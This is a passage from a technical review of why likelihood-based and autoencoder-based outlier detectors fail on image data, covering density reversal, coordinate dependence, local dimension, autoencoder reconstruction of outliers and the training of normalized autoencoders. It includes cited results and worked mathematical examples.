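In practice, outliers are not labeled in advance, so Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, uses a ResNet-152 image classifier trained on ImageNet to estimate how much each input differs from the inliers. It stores the classifier's features for every inlier and finds the highest cosine similarity λ between a test image's features and the stored set. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image and computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. Images less similar to the inliers get more noise and therefore a lower likelihood.

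They tested SPEM with a Residual Flow on ten pairs of datasets. The AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992, and the lowest AUC over the ten pairs was 0.921, for FashionMNIST against MNIST. But λ alone, without any flow, did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. The exception was SVHN against CIFAR-100, where both AUCs exceeded 0.998.

Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats λ when λ is already accurate. To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that had an AUC of only about 0.76. With SVHN as the inlier set, SPEM then reached an AUC between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the flow's likelihood alone has an AUC above 0.99 on those pairs, so the test provides little evidence about the pairs where likelihood fails. The ten-pair results show that noise can fix the ranking when another network already separates the outliers from the inliers, but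 they are weaker evidence that low entropy caused the reversal.

### The choice of coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) starts from the principle that whether an object is unusual should not depend on how we represent it. It argues that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density fails this requirement even in one dimension, because a change of coordinates that stretches a region spreads the same probability over more space and so lowers the density.

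Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. If we record z = x² instead, we divide the density by the derivative of x², which is 2x, and get a density of 1 everywhere. If we record w = x⁴, the derivative is 4x³ and the density becomes 1/(2x²).

| Coordinate | Density at the point x = 0.1 | Density at the point x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| z = x² | 1 | 1 |
| w = x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

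All three densities integrate to one and describe the same data. Judged by density, the point x = 0.1 is more unusual than the other point in the first row, equally unusual in the second, and less unusual in the third. The typicality test also fails to distinguish the two points in the second row, because every point there has exactly the average log density.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any density that is positive throughout a convex region, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a change of coordinates that makes the density at every point equal to its score, and it only has to alter one coordinate. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, in two or more dimensions a suitable change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

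They illustrate the problem with 15,625 colored pixels. Nearly all are close to black, and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels spread over a region of color space 1,000 times as large as the white ones do, so both groups have about the same density. A perfect density model would flag only a particular dark gray that is hard to tell from black by eye and accept the white pixels, which stand out.

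Ordinary image processing can change an image's density greatly in high dimensions. If an editing program applies a brightness curve that is twice as steep for dark values as for bright ones, the density of an all-dark image with 3,072 values falls by a factor of 2^3,072, or 2,129 nats, relative to an all-bright one. For comparison, the average log-likelihood under Glow is about 2,290 nats higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

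Yet this argument cannot explain every reversal. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabeling those values does not change their probabilities. The PixelCNN still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not directly apply to discrete data, although the number of brightness levels is also arbitrary.

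The main reply uses Yoon and colleagues' definition of outliers as inputs outside the support of the data distribution. The support does not depend on the coordinates, so a perfect model ranks such outliers last in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 makes its density positive everywhere, including at images of house numbers.

Noise in the inlier distribution would give outliers a nonzero density, but a minute one. If the inliers were 50,000 fixed images plus noise with standard deviation 0.01, an outlier at distance 1 from all of them would typically have a log density thousands of nats lower than an inlier's. A perfect model would still rank the two correctly in pixel coordinates, but the noise removes the guarantee that the ranking will hold under every change of coordinates.

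A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because both densities change by the same factor. The ratio also removes the entropy term. If r is the density of a reference model, the average of log p − log r over the outliers is KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p), because H(Q) cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give this cancellation as a reason why background models and compressors succeed, and Zhang and Wischik call the likelihood ratio a principled method, not just a fix.

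The result still depends on the reference. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a likelihood ratio had an AUC of 0.851 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.087 for MNIST against FashionMNIST, where the plain likelihood reached 0.979.

### Errors in the fitted model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the fitted model. They first show that no detector can recognize every kind of outlier, because a detector reduces each input to a score, and many different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores. For example, moving each draw from a high-dimensional Gaussian onto a fixed line through the center, without changing its distance from the center, gives points that vary in only one direction. Their likelihoods still have exactly the same distribution as those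 of the original draws, so likelihood and typicality both have an AUC of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every score has blind spots of this kind, even with perfect knowledge of the inliers. Using more statistics narrows these blind spots but does not remove them. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) test batches with likelihoods from many parts of a probabilistic circuit, a model built from sums and products of simple distributions. They report better detection than with typicality on tabular data and MNIST. But they note that their distance is zero for any outlier distribution with the same average as the inliers on every one of those likelihoods.

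A detector therefore needs some assumption about which outliers matter. Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, since even an infinite sample from CIFAR-10 should not contain a house number. The true density is then zero on every outlier and positive on every inlier, so the true likelihood has an AUC of 1. A model that assigns higher density to SVHN must have put density where there should be none. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem agree. If the supports are disjoint and the model is perfect, KL(Q‖p) is infinite and no difference in entropy can outweigh it, so the finite log-likelihoods that real models give to outliers suggest a poor fit.

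The two sides mostly describe different cases. Two species of bacteria can share a stretch of DNA, so a fragment from a new species may lie within the support of the known species' distribution. In such cases, no detector can completely separate inliers from outliers, and even a perfect model can assign higher density to outliers because of their low entropy or the choice of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong model can then detect outliers better than the perfect one. A model with density proportional to P(x)/Q(x) would rank inputs optimally, although it misrepresents the inliers.

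When the supports are disjoint, density, entropy and coordinates cannot make a perfect model fail, though they can help explain why a good but imperfect model fails so badly. Suppose a model puts one billionth of its probability on a region of outliers. This lowers its average log-likelihood on the training data by about a billionth of a nat per example, and a person would have to generate around a billion images to see one from that region. Suppose the region also has the same shape as the inlier region but is 1 percent narrower in each of 3,072 directions. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 26 trillion, so the model's density there is about 26,000 times as high as on the inliers.

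An error that small hardly affects held-out likelihood or the quality of generated images, so better generative models may not remove the reversal. Residual Flows and continuous flows still assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Estimation error alone also does not explain why the misplaced density falls on SVHN rather than on other images. Kirichenko and colleagues give a partial explanation for flows, whose layers learn relations between neighboring pixels that also hold in other datasets.

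### Local dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes where high density and tiny probability can occur together. Real images have a low intrinsic dimension, so they lie near thin surfaces in the input space. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which such a surface extends at a given point. A model's density can be very high around a low-dimensional surface while the total probability there is close to zero, because the region around the surface has so little volume.

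Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The inlier component is a flat disk, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The outlier component is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and a tiny probability δ. The density at the center of the needle exceeds that at the center of the disk when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one millionth and ε = one ten-millionth, the needle's center is about ten times as dense as the disk's, but only one draw in a million comes from the needle.

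This also suggests why the reversal usually occurs only when the outliers are simpler than the inliers. Only simpler outliers can have high density and still have almost no total probability. If the outliers had a higher local dimension than the inliers, a high density around them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an input as an inlier only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate local dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to images, by counting the directions that the map stretches by more than a threshold set from the training data. Adding the dimension condition raised Glow-type flows' AUC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.073 to 0.951 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. For CelebA, the AUC rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. A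 diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 improved by similar amounts on SVHN and CelebA.

These figures differ from ordinary AUCs because the method has two thresholds. Many combinations of thresholds can give the same false-positive rate, and Kamkari and colleagues use the one that catches the most outliers, which can only be found by using the outliers themselves. The method also cannot score below plain likelihood on this measure, since a low enough dimension threshold disables the second condition. It is therefore somewhat less impressive that the method matched likelihood on the pairs where likelihood already worked. The gains on the difficult pairs are still large, and they show that local dimension carries information that likelihood lacks.

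Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably do not overlap, but they reject poor fit as the cause. They found that flows give outliers higher likelihood than the flows' own generated images, so the reversal does not arise simply because the models generate the wrong images. The density can still be wrong at the outliers, and Kamkari and colleagues say that the model departs from the true distribution around a set of very small volume. Such an error can involve a negligible amount of probability and still determine how images rank by likelihood.

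### Testing whether the latent values look like noise

Wang and colleagues kept the idea of typicality but looked for a more informative test than distance from the center. Their example is a long sequence that repeats the two coordinates of a point on a circle of radius √2. The average square is exactly 1, so the sequence lies in the middle of the Gaussian shell and passes the typicality test, even though it is plainly not random noise.

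Wang and colleagues' white noise test predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and checks whether the errors are correlated. On inliers, a correct model's errors are uncorrelated, so strong correlation suggests an outlier. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the test's AUC was 0.83 for SVHN and 0.97 for CelebA. With a simple linear predictor, it was 0.95 for SVHN but only 0.67 for CelebA. They conclude that much of the standard benchmark can be solved using linear correlations between pixels, without representing what the images show.

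Bomatter and colleagues applied a similar idea to a continuous flow in May 2026. Their method, Signal in the Noise, runs the flow backwards to turn an image into latent values. If the flow is perfect, an inlier's 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The method checks this with two statistics. The first, Anderson–Darling, measures how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The second takes the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the values vary at each frequency, and divides its standard deviation by its mean. The result is about 1 for white noise and higher when the values form a pattern. The method converts both statistics to percentiles among held-out inliers and uses the larger percentile as the outlier score.

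| Inliers | Outliers | AUC, single-image typicality | AUC, Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.986 |

It also beat plain likelihood on every pair except SVHN against CelebA, where both were close to 1. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.85 over 19 kinds of corruption, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. Its lowest result was 0.60, for changes in contrast. Unlike the other scores tested, it was not strongly related to an image's compressed size.

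The test uses only the map between images and noise, not the density, so it depends on the particular map that the flow learns. Le Lan and Dinh's second result implies that another map could produce the same Gaussian distribution while swapping the positions of an inlier and an outlier. However, calibration on held-out inliers controls the false alarm rate even when the flow is inaccurate.

But an error in the flow can still affect which inliers the test flags. Large areas of plain background remain visible in the latent values when they should have turned into noise. This happens with CIFAR-10 photographs as well as SVHN images, so some of the highest outlier scores go to inliers with plain backgrounds.

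## Proofs and experiments on autoencoders that reconstruct outliers

Autoencoder training minimizes the average reconstruction error over inliers alone, so the loss doesn't penalize a network for reconstructing outliers well. Its error on inputs unlike the training data depends on how it generalizes.

### The linear case

Suppose a linear autoencoder with one latent dimension is trained on points that lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1. The encoder keeps the horizontal coordinate, and the decoder returns it with a vertical coordinate of zero. The autoencoder reconstructs (0, 3) as (0, 0), so the squared error is 9 and the detector flags the point. It reconstructs (1000, 0) exactly, so the error is zero and the detector misses the outlier. If noise moves some inliers slightly off the axis, they get higher outlier scores than (1000, 0).

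This network performs principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the d directions in which they vary most. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that PCA always has this weakness. Let the columns of a matrix V be the d directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. PCA reconstructs a row vector x, measured from the mean of the data, as xVVᵀ. Now choose any d numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

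aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

and the error at a is zero. Nothing limits the size of c. Starting at the edge of the projected data and moving outward, a gets arbitrarily far from every training point while its error stays at zero.

The proof carries over to linear autoencoders of any depth. At the global optimum, the encoder has the form VC for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ. C and C⁻¹ cancel, which leaves PCA. Adding bias terms doesn't help, since the best biases subtract the mean and add it back. Bouman and Heskes trace the argument to Bourlard and Kamp (1988), so the flaw was known long before deep autoencoders became popular for outlier detection.

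In the example, the error is zero along the whole axis, so exp(−error) has an infinite integral and cannot be normalized into a density.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes construct a case in which these units don't prevent the failure. Suppose the data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the encoder has a single unit

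h = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1)

The decoder outputs (h − 1, h − 1), so the network copies all the training data perfectly. It also copies (1000, 1000), because the unit stays on. The unit switches off for (−1000, −1000), so the network outputs (−1, −1), which is a huge error. The construction proves that perfectly reconstructed outliers exist for one simple dataset, but not that every ReLU network has them.

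They then trained small autoencoders with one latent dimension on two-dimensional data, using 100 points per cluster or curve. A ReLU network trained on a single Gaussian cluster reconstructed points almost perfectly in a region well outside the data, with lower error than in much of the region the data occupied. Points scattered around a parabola gave similar results, even with a deeper network. This is probably because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network becomes linear there. The low-error region need not extend forever, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly.

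Sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, did better. With one cluster, the region of low error ended at the edge of the data. But with two clusters, a band of low error appeared between them, and points in the band had lower errors than many inliers. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent dimensions on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of latent points into images, passed each image through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error. One decoded image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

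These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat because the test images all came from the decoder manifold, the set of points that the decoder can output. Real handwriting contains details that two latent numbers cannot encode, so even a handwritten 4 has a sizable error, whereas a decoded image contains only what the decoder can produce. A low error on this manifold is therefore not always a fault. In the second experiment, one low-error region at the edge of the training data produced slanted 1s, which a user would probably accept as inliers. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next.

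The same network was better at detecting real outliers. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reproduced the autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven. Its AUC was 0.866, or 0.893 with nine latent dimensions. So the detector usually works on real digits, although the decoded images show that it can miss obvious outliers. It did poorly on the digit 1, which it reconstructed with low error despite never having trained on it.

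### Clusters, familiar parts and large latent spaces

Yoon and colleagues illustrate three ways an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct outliers. One is interpolation between clusters. They trained an autoencoder with one latent dimension on two separate patches of points in the plane. The decoder is continuous, so its outputs form an unbroken curve, which has to cross the gap to reach both patches. Outliers in the gap lay close to the curve and had smaller reconstruction errors than some inliers.

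Linear networks interpolate even more broadly. If a linear map copies two vectors u and v, it must also copy u + v and every other linear combination of them. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness, where a network that should copy only two lines copies the whole plane containing them. A nonlinear network can learn to copy the two lines alone, but the training loss does not favor that solution. Yamaç and colleagues suggest that the digit 1 goes undetected because it lies in the space spanned by 4, 5 and 7.

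Autoencoders can also recombine familiar parts. Yoon and colleagues tested this with two sets of altered MNIST images. For the half digits, they blanked out the top or bottom half of each image. For the joined digits, they put the top of one digit above the bottom of a different one, with a blank strip in between. They then trained several models on ordinary MNIST digits and measured the AUC:

| Outliers | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
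|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half digits | 0.523 | 0.999 | 0.154 | 0.948 |
| Joined digits | 0.761 | 0.992 | 0.334 | 0.445 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from other alphabets) | 0.885 | 0.995 | 0.665 | 0.653 |

The plain autoencoder was barely better than chance on half digits. It seems to copy each part of an image separately, whether or not the parts belong together. But a half digit also has fewer strokes to reconstruct, which lowers its error even without recombination. The joined digits are a cleaner test because both halves contain strokes. The autoencoder failed less often on these, giving the joined digit a lower error than the real digit in about a quarter of pairings.

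The normalized autoencoder has the same architecture as the plain one, so its higher scores come from the difference in training. But normalization alone cannot explain them, because PixelCNN++ is also exactly normalized, yet it ranked both kinds of altered digit backwards.

The size of the latent space also matters. When Yoon and colleagues left the digit 9 out of training, the autoencoder reconstructed 9s well only if it had many latent dimensions. They suspect that a large latent space spreads each image over many numbers, which makes it easier to describe parts of the image separately and recombine them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

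### Why ruling out the identity map is not enough

An autoencoder can copy many outliers without learning the identity map, which copies everything. Yoon and colleagues' MNIST autoencoder copied a blank image, Omniglot characters and fragments of digits, but failed to copy a picture of a shirt. Much early work on regularized autoencoders tried to stop the network from learning the identity map.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, prove that a small bottleneck rules out the identity map. In their network, one linear layer reduces D features to d latent numbers, and another expands them back to D. Copying every feature vector requires the product of the two weight matrices to be the D × D identity. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknowns, from which Cai et al. conclude that no solution exists when d is below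 D/2. Matrix rank gives a stronger result, because the product has rank at most d and so cannot be the identity for any d below D.

The autoencoder still copied lesions in medical images even when the identity was ruled out. On a collection of chest X-rays, the AUC was only 0.605 with 128 latent dimensions, which is below the threshold D/2 of 512. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which rewards the network for keeping information about healthy tissue but does not penalize it for keeping information about lesions. An ideal latent code would contain everything needed to rebuild healthy tissue and nothing about lesions.

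### What earlier remedies leave unpenalized

Shrinking the bottleneck does not always stop an autoencoder from reconstructing outliers. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) argues that detection should work best when the latent space has exactly as many dimensions as the data. The linear example meets this condition, with one latent dimension for data on a line, but it still reconstructs the outlier (1000, 0) exactly.

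The best size also varies between datasets. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MedIAnomaly*, a benchmark of 30 methods on seven medical datasets, measured the AUC of a plain autoencoder at different latent sizes. The columns give the number of latent dimensions:

| Inliers and outliers | 128 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.605 | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.729 | 0.665 |
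| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.486 | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.708 | 0.366 |
| Skin images (ISIC2018) | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.678 | 0.610 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon16) | 0.301 | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.345 | 0.339 |

Four dimensions gave the best results on chest X-rays but were far too few for brain scans, where using only one reversed the ranking. On tissue slides, the ranking was reversed at every size. Choosing the best size therefore requires examples of the outliers.

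Other remedies change the training task. A denoising autoencoder learns to recover clean training images from corrupted copies, so it learns not to reproduce the corruption. This affects only inputs near the training data, and Yoon and colleagues point out that regions farther away can still have falsely high density. A contractive autoencoder penalizes the latent code for changing quickly around each training point, which also doesn't constrain distant inputs.

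The kind of corruption matters a lot. Yamaç and colleagues found that denoising barely improved the MNIST detector. In *MedIAnomaly*, a denoising network trained on coarse, blotchy noise had an AUC of 0.861 on the RSNA chest X-rays, compared with 0.675 for the plain autoencoder, but it did worse than the plain autoencoder on skin images. The denoising network also had a different architecture, so the noise may not account for the whole gain on X-rays.

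Yamaç and colleagues add a penalty when the autoencoder reconstructs a corrupted image too closely. They trained on clean photographs and tested on 16 sets of degraded ones. The plain autoencoder reconstructed strongly blurred photographs almost as accurately as clean ones, and its average AUC was 0.504. The penalty raised the average to 0.929. The training corruptions included blur and noise but not rain, yet the AUC for rain was 0.946, so the penalty also helped detect some unfamiliar outliers. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the neighborhoods that the corruptions sample.

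Memory modules restrict what the decoder receives. MemAE, the best-known example, stores typical latent codes from training and rebuilds each input from a combination of them. This can distort new inliers, because the network loses some of its ability to generalize. MemAE also assumes that outliers have distinctive latent codes. In *MedIAnomaly*, the codes of healthy and abnormal images were mixed, and a combination of healthy codes could reproduce a lesion.

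MemAE had an AUC of 0.696 on the RSNA X-rays and 0.826 on the brain scans, compared with 0.729 and 0.871 for a plain autoencoder with the best latent size. This comparison gives the plain autoencoder an advantage, because its latent size was the one that scored best on the same outliers. When both had 16 latent dimensions, MemAE was slightly better on the X-rays and slightly worse on the brain scans.

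*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) limits the information in the latent code directly. The number of latent dimensions is a poor measure of that information, since a single real number can in principle hold any amount. The method maps each latent value into the range from 0 to 1 and adds random noise, which limits how much information the value can carry. One setting allows about two bits for each of 32,768 values, or about half the bits in the raw image. Over the seven *MedIAnomaly* datasets, the noise raised the average AUC from 0.590 to 0.805 without corrupting the inputs.

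This is strong evidence that outlier reconstruction depends on how much information gets through. But like the normalization constraint, the cap limits a total without determining how the network uses it, so a network can still use some of its bits to encode lesions.

### The case for plain autoencoders

The best recent defense of plain autoencoders comes from the same medical research. Cai and colleagues argue that earlier papers underestimated them by using weak implementations. Their own simple autoencoder had an AUC of 0.995 on Hyper-Kvasir, a set of gastrointestinal images, and 0.964 on OCT2017, a set of retinal scans for which an earlier paper had reported 0.830. They conclude that these two datasets are too easy to compare methods on, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the autoencoder detects harder outliers. They also tested three more elaborate ways of restricting the latent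 space, and none did better overall on the benchmark's seven datasets than reducing its size.

They also found that the choice of distance can matter more than the network. When they kept the architecture the same but compared features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels, the AUC rose from 0.675 to 0.875 on the RSNA X-rays and from 0.368 to 0.761 on tissue slides, but fell from 0.745 to 0.684 on skin images. Some apparent failures of autoencoders are therefore due to measuring distance in pixels. The improvement relies, though, on a second network trained on a large collection of other images.

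Hanaoka and colleagues likewise describe autoencoders as among the most competitive methods for medical images. The plain autoencoder in *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* (2026) also matched earlier published results. Good results on brain scans need some caution, however, because a baseline in *MedIAnomaly* that uses only image brightness had an AUC of 0.804 on them, against 0.859 for the autoencoder. The 2026 paper notes that the useful signals in brain scans are mostly differences in brightness.

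These results show that plain autoencoders can be good detectors. Bouman and Heskes do not deny this, but they object that a user who has only inliers cannot tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail. They recommend searching its latent space for images that it reconstructs well but that look wrong, using a grid if the space has two dimensions and gradient-based optimization if it has more. Such a search can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. The normalized autoencoder makes a similar search part of its training and raises the error at the points it finds, so the normalization constant acts as a regularizer.

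## How the normalized autoencoder is derived and trained

In the normalized autoencoder (NAE), Yoon and colleagues use the reconstruction error l(x) as the energy in the Gibbs form, so that every input x has the density

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−l(x)/T) over all inputs. The error is usually the squared distance, though other distances work too. An image generator from 2016, the energy-based GAN, already treated reconstruction error as an energy. Yoon and colleagues point out that it did not turn this energy into a density, and that it relied on a separate network to produce samples.

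Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −l(x)/T − log Z. Since T and Z are the same for every input, a higher reconstruction error l(x) always means a lower likelihood, so these two classic outlier scores rank inputs identically. In a variational autoencoder, the two rankings can differ.

### The loss and its gradient

Maximum likelihood training minimizes the average of −log p(x) over the data:

L = E_data[l(x)]/T + log Z

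The first term is the plain autoencoder's loss divided by T. The second term, log Z, is new. Z is large when the autoencoder reconstructs many inputs well, so this term penalizes copying too much.

Computing Z for images is hopeless, but training only needs the gradient of log Z with respect to the network's weights. Writing ∇ for that gradient,

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇exp(−l(x)/T) dx = −(1/T) ∫ p(x) ∇l(x) dx

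The last integral is the average of ∇l(x) over points drawn from the model's own density. The full gradient is therefore

∇L = (1/T) (E_data[∇l(x)] − E_model[∇l(x)])

Each update moves the weights against this gradient. The first average lowers the error on training data, and the second raises the error on negative samples, which are points drawn from p. When p matches the data distribution, the two averages cancel and the updates stop.

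Yoon and colleagues argue that this prevents outlier reconstruction. An outlier with low error has high density, so it should appear among the negative samples, and the next update will make its reconstruction worse. However, how often a region is sampled depends on its probability, not its density, so exact maximum likelihood training is good at removing large regions of reconstructed outliers but almost never samples tiny ones.

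### Why the data density is the optimum

Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, identify the best possible solution by treating the energy E(x) as a function that can take any value at any point. Let P be the data distribution, and change the energy by a small amount δ(x) at each x. The average energy of the data changes by ∫P(x)δ(x)dx, and log Z changes by −(1/T)∫p(x)δ(x)dx. The loss therefore changes by

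(1/T) ∫ [P(x) − p(x)] δ(x) dx

At a minimum of the loss, this must be zero for every δ, which requires p = P. The loss is convex in E, so it has no worse local minima. At the optimum, the energy is −T log P(x) plus a constant.

The proof assumes that the network can produce any energy function, which real networks cannot. In an autoencoder with a bottleneck, for example, every reconstruction lies on the decoder manifold, so the error at x is at least the squared distance from x to that manifold. This restriction helps detect outliers far from the manifold, since the network cannot reconstruct them well.

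The proof also uses the true data distribution, whereas training uses a finite sample. The proof further assumes that the negative samples come from p, and this assumption causes most of the problems in practice.

An NAE that recovers the data density perfectly can still reconstruct outliers well where they overlap with inliers. If the inlier and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, a perfect fit would require infinite energy, and so infinite reconstruction error, on the outliers. This is impossible when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a real NAE can at best make the outliers very improbable.

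### A linear example

In a simple example, an autoencoder has a single input number x and one weight w. The encoder multiplies x by w, and the decoder multiplies the result by w again, so the copy is w²x and the error is (1 − w²)²x². The data in this example have mean 0 and variance 2, and T = 1.

A plain autoencoder minimizes the average error, which is 2(1 − w²)². The minimum is at w² = 1, where the network is the identity map. Its error is zero for every input, so it cannot detect outliers.

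For the NAE, let a = (1 − w²)². The density is proportional to exp(−ax²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2a), and Z is √(π/a). The loss is

L = 2a + ½ log(π/a)

Its derivative with respect to a is 2 − 1/(2a), the mean square of the data minus the mean square of the negative samples. It is zero at a = 0.25, so w² = 0.5 is a solution. (The other is w² = 1.5, where the copy overshoots by as much as it fell short before.)

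| w² | Variance of negative samples | Average error on inliers | Error at x = 10 | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 | −2.572 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 25 | −1.766 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | −2.895 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At w² = 0.9 the network reconstructs inliers very well, but its negative samples have variance 50 and fall far outside the data. Training raises the error on these samples, which moves w² back toward 0.5. The fitted NAE reconstructs x = 10 as 5, an error of 25, while the average inlier has an error of 0.5. It can therefore detect the outlier, but it reconstructs inliers less accurately than the plain autoencoder, which reconstructs them perfectly.

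These errors depend on the temperature. For a general T, the solution is a = T/4, so at T = 0.01 the average inlier error is 0.005 and the error at x = 10 is 0.25, still 50 times the inlier average. As T approaches zero, the solution approaches the identity map.

Yoon and colleagues prove a general version for a linear encoder W and decoder Wᵀ. The error is xᵀ(I − WᵀW)²x, so the density is a Gaussian whose inverse covariance matrix is 2(I − WᵀW)²/T. If the network copies any direction perfectly, Z is infinite and the density is not valid. If the latent space has at least as many dimensions as the input, W can produce any covariance matrix. Maximum likelihood then gives the covariance of the data, assuming the data have mean zero, so the trained linear NAE is a Gaussian fitted to the data. A plain linear autoencoder of the same size learns the identity map instead.

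When a linear NAE has fewer latent dimensions than input dimensions, it can adjust its variance in only as many directions as it has latent dimensions. In every other direction the reconstruction is zero, which fixes the variance at T/2.

### Langevin sampling

For a neural network, there is no formula for drawing from p directly. The usual method is Langevin sampling, which starts at some point x and repeatedly applies the rule

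x_new = x − (λ/T) ∇l(x) + σε

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights, λ is the step size, and ε is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, with variance 1 in each coordinate. The gradient term moves the point toward lower error, and the noise keeps it from settling at a minimum. If σ² = 2λ and the steps are small, a long enough chain produces points distributed according to p, wherever it started.

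In the fitted linear example, the error is 0.25x² and its slope is x/2. With λ = 0.1, the rule becomes x_new = 0.95x + 0.447ε. The chain's variance settles at 2.05, close to the correct value of 2. The excess comes from the finite step size. A Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed step, can remove it.

A chain that starts at x = 10 is still at 6.0 on average after 10 steps, and at 0.8 after 50, so short chains depend on their starting points. This example has only one low-error region, but an autoencoder can have many, separated by high-error barriers. The time a chain needs to cross a barrier grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height divided by T. Training needs new negative samples for every update, which leaves too little time for such crossings.

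### Contrastive divergence and its persistent variant

Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training example and runs it for a few steps, sometimes only one. This takes little computation, but the negative samples stay close to the data. If the autoencoder reconstructs outliers in a region far from the data, no chain reaches them, so training never raises their reconstruction error. Hinton's original article acknowledged this possibility. Denoising autoencoders have much the same weakness.

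Persistent contrastive divergence instead continues each chain from where it stopped at the previous update. The network changes little with each update, so a chain can travel a long way over many updates. But the chains can bunch together in a few low-error regions. Training then raises the error there, the chains move on together, and the density estimate oscillates while other regions go unvisited. A common remedy is to restart about 5 percent of the chains from random noise at each update, so that the average chain lasts about 20 updates.

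Restarting from noise can create a different problem. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks whose single output is the energy. When the chains were short, started from noise and had little noise added along the way, the network learned an energy slope just steep enough to turn random pixels into realistic images in the steps available. When they allowed more steps, the slope became proportionally gentler. The final images resembled the data, so the two halves of the gradient nearly canceled and training looked stable, but the energy did not describe the data's density.

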